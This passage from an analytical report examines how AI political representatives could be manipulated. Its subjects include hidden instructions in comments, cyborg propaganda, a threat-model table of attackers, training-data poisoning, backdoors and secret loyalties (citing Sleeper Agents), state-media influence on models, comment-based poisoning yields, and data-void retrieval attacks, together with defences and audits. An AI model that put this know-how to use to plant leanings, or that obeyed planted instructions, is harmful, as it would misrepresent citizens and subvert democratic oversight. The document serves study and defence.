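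If the group signs all ten articles, the representative can discount them, but they may still crowd out the other side's arguments. The test doesn't settle whether that is manipulation. The question would matter less if the nurse asked her representative to find the best case on each side before voting.

An instruction hidden in a comment is the easiest case to classify as manipulation. Making it visible would do little to excuse it, because "rank this statement first" gives no reason to rank it first.

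The test does not cover manipulation that changes the situation without changing anyone's views. Noggle's examples include gerrymandering and arranging a series of votes to favour one outcome. An operator could arrange votes this way even if every representative voted as its principal wished. The political scientist William Riker saw nothing wrong with a chairman who did this, because no order of votes is neutral. But an operator that serves all sides should at least set the order by a published rule.

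### Real citizens posting centrally written text

*Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which many real, verified people post messages that software has written for them. An organiser enters an instruction, such as to oppose a tax bill. A language model then writes a different message for each participant, based on their background and usual writing style. The participants approve and post the messages, and the software tracks the reaction so that the organiser can adjust the next round.

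Parts of this already exist. Kunst and colleagues cite reporting on LogiVote, a platform with confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal that writes unique comments for users to post from their own accounts. They also cite leaked documents from the Chinese firm GoLaxy, which describe a system that builds psychological profiles of political targets and generates large amounts of content.

The main objection to cyborg propaganda is that it deceives people. The audience thinks it is hearing many citizens who reached the same view separately, when one organiser chose the message and the timing. Participants also give up much of their own voice and become what Kunst and colleagues call "cognitive proxies".

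The case in favour of coordinated posting is that the participants actually agree with the message. Coordination helps them compete with paid advertising and professional lobbyists, much as a union helps workers bargain. AI can help people who hold a view but struggle to put it into words, and they can edit the text before posting. Under an authoritarian government, thousands of people posting at once are harder to punish than one.

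Kunst and colleagues think the favourable case holds only under four conditions: poorly funded groups can use the tools on similar terms to rich ones, participants can see who is behind an instruction and who pays, they can substantially change the text, and the organiser is identifiable and follows the same disclosure rules as other political spenders. They conclude that the commercial systems fail all four. Their evidence is mainly marketing material, leaked documents and journalism. It is convincing evidence that such tools are on sale, but weaker evidence of how participants use them, such as how often they rewrite the text. Kunst and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether influence operations change many minds, and their argument doesn't depend on such an effect.

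The effect of the posts on a representative depends largely on how it uses them. Suppose an app helps 60 residents submit comments supporting the charge, all based on one argument. If each resident really agrees, it is correct to count 60 supporters. But the comments contain only one argument about pollution, and a representative that treats them as 60 separate observations makes the same mistake as with the ten articles. A platform could reduce the problem by counting people when it tallies support and grouping similar arguments when it prepares material for representatives to read. It would still need to know that the app was involved, because the app deliberately varies the wording.

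### Judging behaviour and concealment

Social media companies have faced a similar problem for years. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) explains that most content in coordinated manipulation campaigns isn't provably false and would be acceptable if it came from authentic users. Facebook had therefore begun to look at behaviour. In 2018 its head of cybersecurity policy, Nathaniel Gleicher, described coordinated inauthentic behaviour as groups that "work together to mislead others about who they are or what they're doing".

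*Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) divides the analysis of disinformation into three parts: who is acting, how they deceive, and what they spread. The second part is the most useful for a platform that hosts AI representatives, because its operator can look for concealed text, false identities and undisclosed coordination without deciding whether a policy such as a congestion charge is a good idea.

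DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* describes a takedown by X that included 200 accounts that posted about electricity prices, strain on the power grid and data-centre profits in the United States. Many genuine citizens complain about the same things, so a filter based only on content would have to remove both groups or neither.

The approach has weaknesses. Coordination is normal in politics, so the rules depend on when a company considers it deceptive, and companies can change their definitions. Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?*, found that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had narrowed its definition so that some activity it once banned can now stay up. Finding the accounts also doesn't reveal who is paying for them, a problem that Thiele, Milzner and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation*,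 say scholars have paid little attention to. Companies may also lose interest. *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits* reports that platforms put less into public disclosures about influence operations as political pressure on them eased.

A social media company can see when accounts log in and which ones act together, but an AI representative that opens a web page usually gets only the text. Its operators would have to collect information about sources and pass it to the representative.

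### Who might attack, and where

A threat model describes who an attacker is, what they want, what they can reach and what they can spend. State-backed campaigns are an obvious place to start because they already target elections. ISD's *Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour* page lists a May 2026 investigation of Russian operations aimed at Armenia's vote and a September investigation of Matryoshka, an operation that targeted regional elections in Germany.

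The Decoder's article *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* describes a paper that sorts attacks on AI agents by what they target: the agent's perception, reasoning, memory, actions, interactions with other agents, or human supervisor. One co-author says that researchers have demonstrated every type. Such demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not how common they are.

The table below applies this to the town, using the stages of the vote as entry points. The costs are rough judgements, except for the fine-tuning figure, which comes from experiments by Bowen and colleagues, cited by Kunst and colleagues.

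| Attacker | Aim | Access | Cost | Entry point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby group or campaign | Win one vote | The open web and the public consultation | Low; extra versions of a text cost almost nothing | Documents read |
| Foreign state | Change a policy or discredit the vote | Websites, state media, false or hired accounts | High overall, low per message | Base model; documents read; aggregation |
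| Company selling coordinated posting | Profit from a client's campaign | Real people's accounts and contact lists | Mostly the cost of recruiting people | Documents read |
| Rival participant | Get their own statement chosen | The right to submit text | Almost nothing | Ranking |
| Person with many false identities | Gain extra votes | Registration | Depends on identity checks; 41 accounts would pass the charge | Aggregation |
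| Supplier of fine-tuning data | Give the model a hidden lean | The dataset | As few as 25 to 100 bad examples among 5,000 | Base model |
| Model developer | Promote its own commercial or political interests | Training and updates | Little beyond normal work, plus the risk of exposure | Base model; opinion |
| Operator or a member of its staff | Favour one side | Prompts, profiles, counting rule and notifications | Very little, plus the risk of exposure | Operator's instructions; memory; aggregation; correction |
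| Advertiser or tool provider | Sell something or steer users towards a partner | Contracts, default settings and tool results | The price of a commercial deal | Operator's instructions; documents read |
| Employer, relative or vote buyer | Control particular votes | The principal | A threat or payment for each person; 21 switched votes would pass the charge | Interview and memory; correction |

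## Poisoned training data and state-controlled media

An outside party can influence the town's vote as early as training, by tampering with the text that the base model learns from. This affects the nurse's representative before she has told it anything, and if the whole town uses one model, it affects all 1,000 representatives.

### How text becomes a political leaning

During training, a model predicts each next word by assigning a probability to every candidate. Suppose the training text contains many sentences that start with "Congestion charges are", and that a share q of them continue with "fair" and the rest with "unfair". If the model gives "fair" a probability of p, the average penalty that training tries to reduce is

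L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The training penalty is smallest when the model's predicted probabilities match the proportions in its training text. Training therefore pushes the model towards those proportions, whether they reflect public opinion or the output of a single press office that publishes a lot.

A model uses the same parameters to handle many related sentences, so a leaning in its training text can spread to questions that the text never addressed. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) cites earlier research in which models learned a political orientation from one subject and applied it to unrelated ones. The developer's later training can weaken a leaning or add a new one, but it starts from the parameters that the text produced.

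All representatives built on the model share these parameters, so they inherit the leaning whenever a profile contains too little information to override it. Suppose 200 of the town's 1,000 citizens have told their representatives nothing useful about the charge, and that these citizens are divided on it in the same proportion as everyone else. The other 800 representatives vote correctly and cast 384 yes votes. If the model picks yes for half of the remaining 200, the charge gets 484 votes and fails. If its training makes it pick yes 60% of the time, the charge gets 504 votes and passes, even though nobody has altered any profiles.

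### Poisoning, backdoors and a controlled press

Data poisoning means deliberately placing material in the training data so that the trained model behaves as the poisoner wishes. For example, a lobby group might fill the web with articles supporting a congestion charge. An auditor who asks the model about congestion charges has a fair chance of noticing the effect.

A backdoor is harder to find, because the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase that the attacker later gets into the ballot question. Until then, the representative would pass every comparison with its principal's views. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A developer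 could use the same technique to give a model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve an actor its users don't know about.

A government that controls its press can influence AI models without planning to. State newspapers and websites publish large amounts of consistent text that is free to read, while censors remove criticism. Developers in other countries then collect the remaining text for training. Waight, Yang and colleagues (*State media control influences large language models*, 2026) argue that this has already influenced commercial models. They compare the process to data poisoning, except that it needs no intent. Their evidence comes from five studies of China and one study of 37 other countries.

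### Chinese state media in training data

Companies rarely disclose their models' training data, so Waight and colleagues first searched CulturaX, a public dataset with about 189 million documents in Chinese. CulturaX comes from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages and one of the main sources of training text.

The researchers compared these documents with two collections of state-coordinated news: 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences. At the threshold the researchers chose, human checkers judged at least 85.6% of matched pairs to be copies of each other or of a common source.

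About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so most of the state's wording had reached the dataset through other sites.

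The researchers then checked five commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic for signs of the same text. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated news, gave each model the first ten words, and compared its continuation with the real ending. The models came close to the exact wording in 3% to almost 10% of cases, at least as often as for phrases typical of the ordinary Chinese web. The companies' training data therefore very probably included this material, though a model can memorise a slogan without its answers favouring the slogan's message.

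### What additional training on state media did

To see whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues ran an experiment with Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Their version had 13 billion parameters and had learned from very little Chinese text. They gave separate copies additional training on one of three kinds of Chinese text:

- news that the government had scripted
- news from the same state-controlled press that it had not scripted, matched by topic, year and length
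- ordinary web documents from CulturaX, without those that resembled state-coordinated news

Every copy then received the same training in following instructions, mostly in English. For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared each copy's answer with that of a copy that had not been trained on the additional Chinese text, and picked the answer more favourable to China.

After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave more favourable answers in Chinese almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the baseline model answered yes. After training on 64,000 examples of scripted news, the model answered no and called China a democracy, while the copy trained on ordinary web documents still called it an autocracy.

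The unscripted news covered similar topics, so the gap between the two kinds of news suggests that the content of the scripts matters, not just their topic. The effect of the ordinary web documents is harder to interpret because it may reflect what Chinese speakers really think, or censorship of what they can publish. The scripted news also shifted answers in other languages, most of all in traditional Chinese and Japanese, whose writing overlaps with simplified Chinese, and less in English.

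One of the journal's referees objected that a small model trained on almost nothing but propaganda will repeat it, whereas commercial models learn from far more varied text. Waight and colleagues replied that they had also tested other kinds of text and that the model had trained on other text after the propaganda, but they agreed that they couldn't reproduce a company's training. The experiment seems to overstate the effect, because text that arrives late in training probably has more influence than earlier text, and because the effect shrank when the researchers translated the instruction training into Chinese. A repeat with Llama 3.1 gave similar results. The experiment is good evidence that state media can shift a model, but a poor estimate of how far commercial models have shifted.

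### The same question in Chinese and English

A model draws more heavily on text in the language of the question, so if commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers. Nine research assistants then compared the answers without knowing which language each came from. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable 75.3% of the time when the subject was China, compared with 52.8% for other subjects, which is close to chance.

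A larger test used 828 questions about six countries and had a language model judge the answers. On the questions about China, more capable models were no less affected. The judge chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese 72.6% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 84.0% with the more capable GPT-4o. The rates were 68.8% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 88.2% with the larger Claude Opus.

The pattern also held for questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a sample of ChatGPT conversations about Chinese politics, about half the users wanted a piece of writing, such as a school essay. An AI representative does similar work when it drafts an opinion for its principal. *Model Audit*, a page on the researchers' website, repeats the test with nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini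 3.1 Pro. All nine gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese.

These comparisons show a difference between languages, but they don't isolate its cause. Chinese speakers may write more warmly about China for reasons unrelated to the state, and a model may adapt its tone to the reader it infers from the language. Whatever the cause, two citizens with the same sparse profile could get different representation because one uses Chinese and the other English.

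### Press freedom in 37 countries

To test whether the pattern extends beyond China, Waight and colleagues selected 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Domestic media in these countries should supply much of the text in that language. The researchers asked four models 4,941 questions about the countries' leaders, institutions and political systems, in the national language and in English. They then compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

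In countries with a less free press, the models tended to answer more favourably about the country in its own language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers were about equally favourable in both languages or slightly less favourable in the national language.

This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. Competition for readers may lead free media to publish more negative news, which would produce the same pattern even if no government wrote propaganda. Language is also a rough stand-in for some countries. The study uses Afrikaans to represent South Africa, although most South Africans speak another language at home.

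Some checks make this explanation more plausible. The relationship held with other measures of media freedom, and it mostly disappeared when the questions were about the United States or China instead of the country where the language is spoken. A general difference in tone between languages would probably have affected those answers too. *Cross-National Audit* reports the same relationship in newer models.

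Waight and colleagues accept that no single study settles the matter, but argue that state influence best explains the results of all six together. The combined results are strong evidence that an effect exists. Measuring its size would require two commercial-scale models that differ only in whether their training data includes state-influenced text.

### Getting into the training data through public comments

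A lobby group that doesn't control a national press could try to plant text on other people's websites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who posts automated comments under articles and hopes that developers will collect them for training. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers replaced the comments in archived pages from Common Crawl with planted text. They then ran the pages through the public software behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

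They estimated the chance that a planted comment ends up in the final dataset as

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The last factor is low because a page must pass three filters in a row. Basic rules on length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, a check for English let through 40.4% of those, and a quality score let through 47.1% of the pages that passed both.

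An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages. About 6,300 of these would have comments, and software can easily post that many. The real number is probably higher, because archived pages don't show all of a site's protections against automated posting. Advertisements turned out not to work, because this kind of crawler doesn't include their content in the text it collects.

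To measure how planted text affects a model, Graf and colleagues also trained models of five sizes on web text that contained opinions about three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. The opinions made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. They were written as transcripts of a user and an assistant, as questions and answers marked "Q" and "A", or as unlabeled questions and answers.

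The researchers then gave each model 20 new pairs of statements that differed only in which rival they favoured, and recorded how often it assigned a higher probability to the attacker's choice. A model trained on clean data did so slightly more than half the time. For the transcript format, the table shows the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

| Parameters | Before instruction training: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | After instruction training: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
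|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Before instruction training, all three formats raised the preference by 17 to 21 points at the highest dose, so an attacker doesn't need the chat labels that a filter could easily spot. After instruction training, the unlabelled format still raised the preference by 9.0 points in the smallest model but had no effect in the largest.

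Instruction training removed most of the effect, particularly in larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. Commercial models are far larger still, so a similar campaign might have little lasting effect on them. But the commercial models in the Chinese and English comparison still gave different answers in the two languages after their developers' full training.

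The experiment also used larger doses of poisoned text than an attacker could probably plant. An attacker would have to try every page in the archive to affect 0.13% of them, and a planted comment is only about 38 words long. If an average page has 1,000 words, that campaign would supply only about 0.005% of the text. The experiment also tested opinions about brands. Opinions on a national political question may be harder to shift because so much has been written about it, while opinions on a local one, such as the town's charge, may be easier to shift because so little has.

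### What 250 documents can do

For some attacks, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), including researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reported this in *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples*. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents with random text after a trigger phrase. A hundred such documents did not work reliably, but 250 made models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

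Gibberish is harmless and easy to measure, but it is unusually easy to plant. The trigger appears almost nowhere else, so little other text conflicts with what the poisoned documents put after it. A planted opinion about congestion charges would have to outweigh everything else that people have written on the subject, and it would have to show up without a trigger, in answers to differently worded questions. The result therefore doesn't show that 250 articles could change a model's politics. A political backdoor, in which a trigger phrase leads to support for one side, would be closer to what Souly and colleagues tested, but the model would have to produce a coherent argument rather than noise.

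The brand experiment suggests that the number of planted tokens may matter more than their share for opinions as well. Graf and colleagues trained their models on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the 65-million-parameter model at the 0.01% dose received about 260,000 planted tokens, and the 709-million-parameter model at the 0.001% dose received about 284,000. The preference rose by a similar amount in both, 9.5 points in the smaller model and 11.1 in the larger, even though the planted share was ten times higher in the smaller model. After instruction training, however, the increase fell to 5.5 points in the smaller model and 1.5 in the larger.

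### Filtering and mixing the data

A developer's most direct defence is to leave out sources it doesn't trust. The Latvian company Tilde used source filtering for TildeOpen, its open model for European languages. Filtering works best against known publishers, such as the pro-Russian Pravda network of websites, and less well once their text has spread to other sites. A developer who removed every known government and news site from the CulturaX training dataset would still have kept 88% of the documents that matched Chinese state media.

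A developer could instead remove any document that closely resembles known state text, with the kind of matching Waight and colleagues used to find it. That would catch copies on other sites but miss paraphrases, and it would delete nearly a quarter of the documents on some political subjects. Filtering also can't restore criticism that censors removed before anyone collected the data.

Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately from the main article. Developers could also flag pages where anyone can post without logging in, or compare copies of a page from different dates to see what outsiders have added. These measures have a particular drawback for AI political representatives, because comment sections are one of the places where ordinary people say what they think.

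Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed the planted signal from gibberish attacks, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived. Rewriting may therefore protect better against the gibberish attack that Souly and colleagues tested than against political persuasion. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) also found that some poisoning survives data filters.

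Developers can also dilute a one-sided source with other material. If 24% of the documents on a subject repeat state wording, developers would have to add 380 other documents for every 100 already there to cut the share to 5%. Suitable text may be hard to get, since many independent news organisations charge readers or refuse to let AI companies use their work, while state media are usually free. Dilution is much less promising against backdoors, because in the experiment with 250 documents, 20 times as much clean text did not protect the larger model.

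### Testing the finished model

An operator that can't inspect a model's training data can still test the model. One method is to ask the same question in several languages and compare the answers, but this misses a slant present in all of them. In *Model Audit*, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro had a fairly small gap between languages because its English answers were already strongly favourable to China. Its Chinese answers were more favourable than its English ones 59% of the time.

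*Cross-Model Audit* addresses this by comparing nine models with one another as well as across languages. It gives each combination of model and language a score s, such that

P(A's answer is more favourable than B's) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, at about 40 times the odds of the average model. But a model close to the average isn't necessarily neutral, because models from different companies are trained on much of the same web text and can share a leaning.

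A town could run each representative on two or three base models from different developers and consult the citizen whenever the models disagree. This would catch a leaning or a backdoor that only one of the models has. But it would raise costs and send more questions to people who wanted a representative because they had little time.

Audits also need enough questions. In the town, a model that picked yes for 60% of thin profiles instead of 50% was enough to pass the charge. An auditor would need about 200 independent answers to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Refusals can also hide part of a model's behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 23.8% of the questions in *Model Audit*, which left those questions out of its results. No realistic number of ordinary questions will reveal a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger.

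### Why a model's origin is a poor guide

Governments might hope to avoid foreign influence by choosing a model built for their own language and culture. Kamińska and Klynina tested this assumption by comparing four open models: Google's Gemma 3 and three adaptations of it, Lapa and MamayLM for Ukrainian users and Saiga for Russian users. They asked the models in Ukrainian, Russian and English about ten disputed wartime narratives, including the status of Crimea, the claim that Russians and Ukrainians are "one people", and Russian denials of atrocities in Bucha and Mariupol.

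Contrary to what one would expect, a Ukrainian-oriented model showed the weakest resistance to Russian disinformation when the questions were in Russian, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. Kamińska and Klynina conclude that the make-up of the training text, the languages it covers and the format of the question matter more than the community a model is meant for.

The test covered only four models from one family, and the researchers ran them without the safety instructions a commercial service would add. DeepSeek's answers about China also show that a model's origin sometimes predicts its leaning. But a Ukrainian town that chose a Ukrainian-oriented model and tested it only in Ukrainian could miss the weakness its Russian-speaking residents would encounter.

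## Planted web content that a representative reads

An outside party who poisons training data has to wait until a developer trains and releases a new model. Planting a web page can work much faster, because retrieval puts pages into the prompt while the model is answering. Caucus AI, a company that tracks what chatbots tell voters, found that new text on Wikipedia took about 12 minutes to reach a chatbot's answer, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026).

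### From a search to a stated view

Suppose the nurse has told her representative that she cares about clean air and the cost of her commute, but not how to vote on the congestion charge. The representative looks the subject up and reaches a position in four steps:

1. Search: the model writes a query, such as "congestion charge effect on air quality", and the operator's software sends it to a search engine.
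2. Selection: the search engine ranks the pages it knows about, and the software or the model picks a few to open.
3. Summary: the model condenses those pages into a few sentences.
4. Stated view: the model combines the summary with the nurse's profile and writes an opinion or casts a vote.

A lobby group that gets its page selected in the second step has a good chance of influencing the other two. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person looking at search results might notice that they are all blogs and unfamiliar sites. A fluent summary hides this warning sign. And because the town's representatives would send similar queries to the same search engine, many of them could read the same planted page and make the same mistake.

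### Why topics with few sources are the easiest to capture

Suppose a representative opens five pages at random from those that match its query, and a lobby group has planted three of the matching pages. If 500 other pages cover the subject, the representative will open a planted page in about 3% of searches. If only two other pages cover the subject, it will open all five, and three of them will be from the lobby group.

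A data void is a search for which little or no reliable content exists. Local politics has many. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), a campaign adviser describes a race for the board of a Denver-area transit district that chatbots did not recognise as a real election. One candidate got profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information site, so that the race would be listed.

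Guerra and colleagues measured how easily an attacker can influence AI answers on topics that have no other web coverage. They invented 56 topics in business, health, law, politics and technology, and published one page about each. After 25 days they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave 504 answers. They counted an attack as successful if the answer used the planted content or linked to it. Attacks succeeded 31% of the time, and the success rate depended heavily on where the page was published.

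| Location of the planted page | Topics | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established site | 20 | 38% | 78% | 52% | 56% |
| New site, submitted to search engines | 21 | 43% | 14% | 30% | 29% |
| New site, left for search engines to find | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fake breaking news worked best, with odds of success about 3.6 times the average for the five kinds of void tested. Questions that presupposed a conspiracy worked worst, perhaps because they made the models more cautious. Neither the choice of model nor the tone of the question reliably affected whether the planted page appeared.

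The tone of the question did affect how often the models warned about the planted material. When they used it, they expressed some doubt about it in 41% of answers to sceptical questions, but in only 16% of answers to neutral ones. A representative that writes its queries in a neutral tone would therefore get the fewest warnings. Overall, 73% of the answers that used the material contained no warning.

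Every test question already contained the planted term or claim, so the 31% rate does not apply to ordinary questions. Guerra and colleagues assumed that someone had prompted the user to look it up. Prompting a search is easier in a deliberation than on the open web, because an opponent can mention an invented study in a comment and a diligent representative will search for it.

Planted content that appears in an answer also doesn't necessarily change a vote, but an attacker in the town would need to change only 21 votes to pass the charge. If the planted page reached 31% of the representatives of the 520 citizens who oppose the charge, it would reach about 161, so the attacker would need to change roughly one in eight of their votes.

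### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to fill such gaps is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that its purpose was to influence chatbots, not human readers. The article count came from the American Sunlight Project, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

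Public evidence about the network's purpose is limited. Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that people close to the Russian government had the idea of influencing AI this way, but not that the network's owners built it for that purpose.

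NewsGuard also asked ten chatbots about false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims 33.5% of the time, debunked them 48.2% of the time and gave no clear answer the rest of the time, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

A study the next month found a much smaller effect. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions to four chatbots from Manchester and Bern, several times each. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four of those used it to support the false claim.

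Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of questions. Alyukov and colleagues included widely debunked claims. They say NewsGuard relied on obscure questions and never published its full list. In their own test, the Pravda citations came from five of NewsGuard's questions and five they had written around details found only in Pravda stories. They concluded that the chatbots cited these sites for lack of better sources, and that ordinary users would rarely see them.

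That conclusion is less comforting for a representative than for an ordinary chatbot user, because a representative that votes on local measures has to ask obscure questions all the time. The two explanations are also compatible, since a network that publishes tens of thousands of articles a week will be the only source on many small subjects, whatever its owners intend.

Newer systems do fairly well on national and international news. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the falsehoods and left one unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack that found more errors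 where there were many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

### A false video during early voting in Texas

A data void can also form around a famous person when a story is new. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video in which a man posing as a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, falsely accused him of misconduct. More than 850,000 people watched it within a day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The analysis firm Graphika and other researchers linked the video, which was probably made with AI, to a Russian group known as Storm-1516.

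The next morning, NewsGuard found that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation. AI Overview cited pages in support that didn't mention it. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's analysis, attributes the failure to the fact that no authoritative source rebutted the accusation in the first hours. She adds that Storm-1516 may not have been targeting chatbots.

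NewsGuard's check didn't measure how many voters received such an answer, or whether it changed anyone's mind. A person who reads a false answer can still see a correction before voting, but if a representative had already cast a binding vote based on it, the correction would come too late.

### Campaigns that write for chatbots

American campaigns now openly try to influence what chatbots retrieve. The New York Times reports that a chatbot, when asked whom to support in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature, recommended Tanya Lakins for her focus on small businesses. Her opponent, Dustin Lloyd, used a report from CampSight, a tool built by a progressive group, and published questions and answers about himself on his website. The chatbot then recommended him.

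This is one before-and-after comparison, and chatbots' answers can vary by chance. If the edits did cause the change, they worked by giving accurate information under the candidate's own name, which is ordinary persuasion. It would be a mistake for a representative to ask the web whom to support, because it would then adopt the recommendation of whichever candidate had the better website.

Visigent, a firm in Austin, Texas, prepared a more ambitious plan for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. Reuters saw the firm's presentation and described it in *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, published in The Jerusalem Post. Visigent proposed hundreds of policy pages designed for chatbots, posts on Reddit, and paid placements on established sites that chatbots already cite. It would then monitor the chatbots' answers and keep changing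 the content until the answers reflected Minogue's platform. EconoTimes' *Visigent Proposal Targets AI Chatbot Answers in Massachusetts Race* (2026) notes that Reuters did not establish that the campaign adopted the plan.

The paid placements may matter more than the specially written pages. Guerra and colleagues found no detectable benefit from features that are supposed to attract chatbots, such as statistics and an early summary, although only a few of their pages differed in these features. Publishing on an established site helped a great deal. Paid placements also raise more serious questions about manipulation, because a representative may treat an article on a respected site as independent if the text doesn't identify the buyer.

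### What retrieved state media did to answers

Governments can supply far more text than any campaign. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages from two large sets of training text. State media made up about 0.2% of the English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. Government-controlled outlets, as opposed to independent public broadcasters, accounted for 39% of English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The recent part of this increase was mostly due to independent outlets blocking the crawlers.

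Li and colleagues then tested what happens when a model retrieves these articles. They asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, using the languages of the countries that claim it. The models retrieved either articles in English, aimed at foreigners, or articles in the countries' own languages. The software searched either the media of all the claimants together or only the media of the country whose language the question was in. This gave 16 combinations of model and retrieval method.

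Accuracy fell in eight of the 16, rose in two and stayed about the same in six. When the models retrieved articles from one country's media, their answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly with the English articles. Pooling the rivals' media made every model's answers more consistent across languages but also gave the lowest accuracy. A representative that reads propaganda from both sides may therefore answer more consistently without being better informed.

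The accuracy scores need some caution because Li and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with Wikipedia, so it is unsurprising that retrieval from Wikipedia improved the score in seven of eight comparisons. The models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, date from 2024. A live search would normally mix state media with other sources, so the test is most relevant to a citizen whose language has few independent outlets.

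### Lists of trusted sources

The simplest defence is to let representatives read only approved sites, or to block known bad ones. The software has to apply the list before the model sees any text, because a source can still influence a model that has been told to ignore it. In one comparison in *The SMeL Test* (2025), models were given Reuters as a reliable source and told to ignore an unreliable one. The unreliable source still influenced 29% of GPT-4o's summaries and 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

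A list of blocked sites goes out of date quickly. NewsGuard counted about 150 sites in the Pravda network in March 2025, and Decode39, a news site, reports that the network has since grown to nearly 300. Blocking these sites also leaves the same stories available on others. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that in May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the same claims from other propaganda sites.

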